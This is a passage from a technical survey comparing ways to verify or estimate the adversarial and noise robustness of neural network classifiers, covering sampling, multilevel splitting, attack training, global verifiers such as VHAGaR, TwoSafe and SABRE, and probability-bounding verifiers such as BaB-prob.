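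For 50 test images, one study compared the share certified as robust with the share for which splitting estimated the probability of a counterexample as zero. The true share of robust images lies between the two. Splitting relies on random samples, but both limits are certain for these 50 images because splitting excludes an image only after finding a counterexample. An attack could lower the upper limit by finding counterexamples that splitting missed. For the whole input distribution, a sample of 50 images leaves an uncertainty of about 19 percentage points at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality.

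Webb and colleagues' claim that lowering the cut-off makes the upper limit arbitrarily tight holds only if the samples reach every failure region.

The memory a certificate needs depends on how many ReLUs can switch on or off within the neighbourhood. Although the network had only two convolutional and two fully connected layers, the certificates for radii of 0.2 and 0.3 never fit in the graphics card's memory, and those for 0.1 did not fit until the 32nd pass of robust training. The experiment therefore gives only an upper limit at the two larger radii.

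### Does training against attacks also help with noise?

A network with no counterexamples in a neighbourhood cannot fail under random noise there, so training against attacks should help with noise more than training on noise helps against attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PRBench* with 229 networks of ten architectures, trained on seven image datasets. In most cases, training against attacks improved robustness to random noise more than methods designed for that purpose. Training on noise gave almost no protection against strong attacks.

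The table shows their results for one type of network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the average probability that a correctly classified image stays correct under uniform noise:

| Training | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Stays correct, radius 0.03 | Stays correct, radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
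| Most harmful noise samples (Robey and colleagues) | 89.9% | 0% | 98.7% | 68.3% |
| PGD attacks | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness to noise comes "for free" with attack training, and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. But the last two columns leave out images that the network misclassifies without noise, and the attack-trained network misclassifies more of them. Multiplying by the accuracy in the second column gives the approximate share of all images that each network gets right under noise:

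| Radius of noise | Trained on uniform noise | Trained on PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 93% | 84% |
| 0.08 | 86% | 82% |
| 0.10 | 78% | 81% |
| 0.12 | 66% | 80% |

The noise-trained network is therefore the better choice for weak noise, and training it took 3 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for the attack-trained network. The attack-trained network is better when the noise may be stronger than expected. However, its robustness to noise differed more between training and test images, by 11.4 percentage points at a radius of 0.03, compared with 4.8 for the noise-trained network.

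The strictest local threshold in this comparison is t = 0.01, so the benchmark does not cover very rare failures. Of the correctly classified images, 98.0% met this threshold after PGD training and 94.9% met it after noise training.

The third row of the first table also shows that testing with a single attack can overstate a network's robustness. That network classified 33% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, but none under AutoAttack or the Carlini–Wagner attack, another strong method.

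### Comparing two copies of a network

To prove global robustness, a verifier must let the nominal input vary as well as the perturbation. It builds two copies of the network and searches for a pair of inputs, no more than r apart, on which the copies give different answers. If the verifier proves that no such pair exists, the result covers every input in the chosen region. The proof needs no input distribution, and a violation at even a single point would rule it out.

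The verifier must again exempt low-confidence inputs. In the toy classifier, suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between 1 and 2, a square in which only classes A and B can win. A's lead over B is x₁ − x₂, and a perturbation within a radius of 0.1 can reduce it by at most 0.2. Every input with a lead above 0.2 therefore stays in class A, while an input with a lead just below 0.2 can switch to B unless it lies at the edge of the square.

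For a real network, finding this limit is a hard optimisation problem. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues used the verifier Marabou on both copies of the network to check their confidence-based definition. Marabou only handles piecewise linear functions, so they approximated the softmax. Their formula bounds the approximation error at one percentage point for two classes but 51 points for ten, so the method suits problems with few classes.

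Networks with up to 50 neurons were tested on four sets of personal data, such as credit records. The verifier proved the three networks for income, bar exam results and reoffending robust at every confidence above 0.5, taking at most 50 seconds per proof. The credit network had counterexamples at confidence below 0.7, but the verifier proved it robust above 0.75.

### The smallest safe lead

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, look for the smallest lead above which no perturbation can change the answer, as in the toy example. Their tool, VHAGaR, works on pairs of classes:

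1. It writes both copies of the network as a mixed-integer program that searches for the highest lead at which a perturbation still succeeds.
2. It identifies neurons whose values must be equal or ordered in the two copies, which reduces the number of possibilities.
3. It runs an attack that changes both the nominal input and the perturbation, to find a successful pair with a high lead. This gives a lower limit and a starting point for the solver.
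4. The solver narrows the gap between the lower and upper limits until they meet or three hours have passed.

The table shows average results for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05. The limits and the highest lead on real images are percentages of the highest lead that the network can reach on any input:

| Network | Neurons | Smallest safe lead is between | Highest lead on real images | Minutes per pair of classes |
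|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, attack-trained | 100 | 57% and 58% | 73% | 3.9 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 550 | 23% and 44% | 30% | 180 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 2,077 | 25% and 25% | 42% | 4.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), convolutional | 550 | 30% and 59% | 46% | 178 |

VHAGaR solved the problem for the largest network in five minutes but reached the time limit on a smaller one, so running time does not depend on size alone. For the 550-neuron MNIST network, it could prove robustness only for leads above 44% on average, while the highest lead on a real image averaged 30%, so by these figures the proof covers no real images. For the 2,077-neuron network, the proof covers real images with leads between 25% and 42%.

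Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also sampled 70,000 images from the dataset and recorded the highest lead at which a perturbation could change the answer. For the largest network, this was 12%, about half the true value of 25%. But VHAGaR covers every possible pattern of pixels, so its worst case may look like static to a person. For a user who only cares about real digits, 12% may be more accurate.

The second sampling method drew random images and gave 1.4% for the same network. That figure is little evidence of how well sampling can find the worst case, because the method averages over the samples instead of taking the maximum.

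### Tracking the difference between the copies

Because mixed-integer programs can take exponentially long to solve, some verifiers instead calculate a range that is guaranteed to contain the network's output. Calculating this range separately for each copy of the network loses most of the information about how close the two inputs are.

The problem appears in a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and output max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). Bounding each neuron separately puts the output between 0 and 3, which gives a limit of 3 on the difference between the outputs of two copies. If each input differs by at most 0.1 between the copies, each neuron differs by at most 0.2, so following the differences through the network gives a limit of 0.4, while the true maximum is 0.2.

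In 2026, Athavale and colleagues applied this idea with zonotopes, shapes defined by a centre and a set of directions in which a point can move by a limited amount. Their tool, TwoSafe, tracks one zonotope for each copy and a third for the difference. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the zonotopes and tries again. The largest network tested had 500 ReLUs and classified human activity from 561 sensor readings, each scaled to between −1 and 1. For r = 0.001, TwoSafe proved this network robust at every confidence level tested, from 0.6 upwards, in less than three seconds. For r = 0.01, it proved robustness only at 0.99.

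An aircraft collision-avoidance network from the ACAS Xu benchmark took much longer to verify, although it has only 300 ReLUs and five inputs. The proof took 182 seconds at a confidence level of 0.99 and nearly two hours at 0.7, and TwoSafe ran out of time at 0.6. Athavale and colleagues found no input in the tested region that reached the required confidence, so the proof may not cover any inputs. They did find confident inputs for the other networks.

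They also propose a weaker requirement, which forbids a change of answer only if the network is confident both before and after the perturbation. This let them prove that the activity network meets the requirement at r = 0.01 and a confidence of 0.9. It makes sense to use the weaker requirement if a person reviews every low-confidence answer. Otherwise, an attacker could turn a confident correct answer into a low-confidence wrong one without violating it.

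*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* presents SABRE, which also tracks differences. When its bounds are too loose, SABRE picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's value is higher in the first copy and one where it is higher in the second. It checks whether an output number can change by more than a set limit, rather than whether the class can change. It is also incomplete, so it may never prove some true properties, however long it runs.

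SABRE's largest test network had 9,518 neurons, but for images, "global" means a box that extends at most 12/256 of the brightness range around one image. SABRE proved 319 of 817 properties, including the cases that a simpler method had already settled. The share proved ranged from 54% on a fully connected MNIST network to 21% on CIFAR-10.

| Verifier | Region covered | Largest network | Time on that network |
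|---|---|---|---|
| Athavale and colleagues, 2024 | The input space of small data tables | 50 neurons | Most proofs within a minute |
| Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | All possible images | 2,077 neurons | Minutes per pair of classes, with a three-hour limit |
| Athavale and colleagues, 2026 | All sensor readings between −1 and 1 | 500 ReLUs | Under 3 seconds at r = 0.001 |
| SABRE | A small box around one image | 9,518 neurons | 10-minute limit, 50 of 156 properties proved |

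VHAGaR had already handled 2,077 neurons, with a requirement based on the lead, when Athavale and colleagues described global verifiers in 2026 as limited to tens of neurons. That limit may be true for requirements based on softmax confidence.

### Can a proof bound a small probability?

Some verifiers try to prove a limit on how common counterexamples are. One method divides the neighbourhood into boxes, then proves that some contain no counterexamples and that others contain only counterexamples. The remaining uncertainty comes from the undecided boxes.

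At the toy classifier's input (0.6, 0.5), the local failure probability for r = 0.1 is 12.5%. Dividing the neighbourhood into 16 equal boxes leaves two undecided and shows that the probability is between 6.25% and 18.75%. With 10,000 boxes, the limits are 12.25% and 12.75%. These limits are certain because a box's probability under uniform noise is its share of the area.

Since dividing the input space is impractical for images, Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, divide the problem by the states of the neurons instead:

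1. Replace each ReLU that could be on or off with a straight line above it and another below it. This gives two linear functions of the noise that enclose the network's lead.
2. Calculate the probability that each function is positive. These are the lower and upper limits on the probability that the answer stays correct.
3. If the limits do not settle the question, pick a ReLU that could be on or off and treat the two cases separately. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so the limits become tighter.
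4. Add up the limits for all cases, and continue with the case whose limits are furthest apart.

Suppose the network's answer must stay correct with a probability of at least 95%, and the method's first limits on that probability are 90% and 99%. The method then splits the problem into two cases, which contribute 62% to 64% and 34% to 35%. The total is between 96% and 99%, so the network passes. In theory, the method always reaches a decision for ReLU networks, because the lower and upper limits meet once it has fixed the state of every neuron.

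Wang and Tsiotras tested normally distributed noise around single images, with a limit of two minutes per image. The table shows the share of cases that each method settled. The earlier method PROVEN carries out only the first two steps, and PV divides the input space. BaB-prob has two rules for choosing the next neuron, and the table gives the better result:

| Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
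|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers with 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 10% | 92% | 48% |

The limits are certain only if the verifier calculates the probabilities in step 2 exactly. That takes a long time when there are many inputs and many cases, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated these probabilities by plain Monte Carlo. Their results therefore hold with a stated confidence level, above 99.99% in nearly all cases.

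The experiments also allowed a failure probability of 5%. At that level, testing 180 random perturbations without finding a failure gives the same confidence, with no need for a verifier. To show that failures are rarer than one in a billion, the verifier would have to calculate its probabilities to that precision, which would take billions of samples with plain Monte Carlo.

An exact calculation is easy before any splitting, because there is only one linear function. If the lower function's mean is six standard deviations above zero under normally distributed noise, the function is negative with a probability of about one in a billion. But the straight lines in step 1 are valid only within a bounded region, and normally distributed noise can fall outside any such region, so the verifier has to add the probability that it does. A larger region reduces this probability but makes the bounds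 looser.

Sampling can also tighten a verifier's bounds. The verifier can run random inputs through the network, record the range of each neuron's values, and use these ranges in place of the wider ones it can prove. PT-LiRPA takes this approach. Its conclusions hold only at a given confidence level, because an unseen input may push a neuron outside its recorded range. Such inputs may be the ones that cause rare failures.

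### How do the methods compare?

The table covers the main methods. The network sizes are only roughly comparable, because some studies count neurons and others count parameters.

| Method | What it can prove | What it assumes | Rarest failure | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | An upper limit on the failure probability, with a confidence level | Independent samples from the right distribution | One in a million takes 4.6 million clean samples (δ = 0.01) | ImageNet classifiers with up to 50 million hidden units |
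| ε-nets | A limit on the share of confident inputs that are fragile, with a confidence level | The right distribution and a reliable robustness oracle | Fragile inputs that make up 1% of confident ones, however rare their counterexamples | 9.5 million parameters with an attack as oracle, 1.7 million with a formal tool |
| Multilevel splitting | That a counterexample exists; its probability is an estimate, and zero proves nothing | A margin that leads towards the failures, and enough random moves | Cut-offs down to 10⁻¹⁰⁹, with accuracy checked only for much more common failures | ImageNet classifiers such as ResNet50 |
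| Probability-bounding verifiers | Lower and upper limits on the failure probability, certain if the calculation is exact | A known noise distribution | No limit in theory; 5% in the BaB-prob tests | 10 layers of 1,024 neurons |
| Exact global verifiers | That no sufficiently confident input in the region has a counterexample nearby, with certainty | A bounded input region and a suitable confidence level | Any, including a single point | 2,077 neurons for all possible images |
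| Attacks | That a counterexample exists; a failed attack proves nothing | Usually access to the gradient | Any that the search can reach | ImageNet classifiers |
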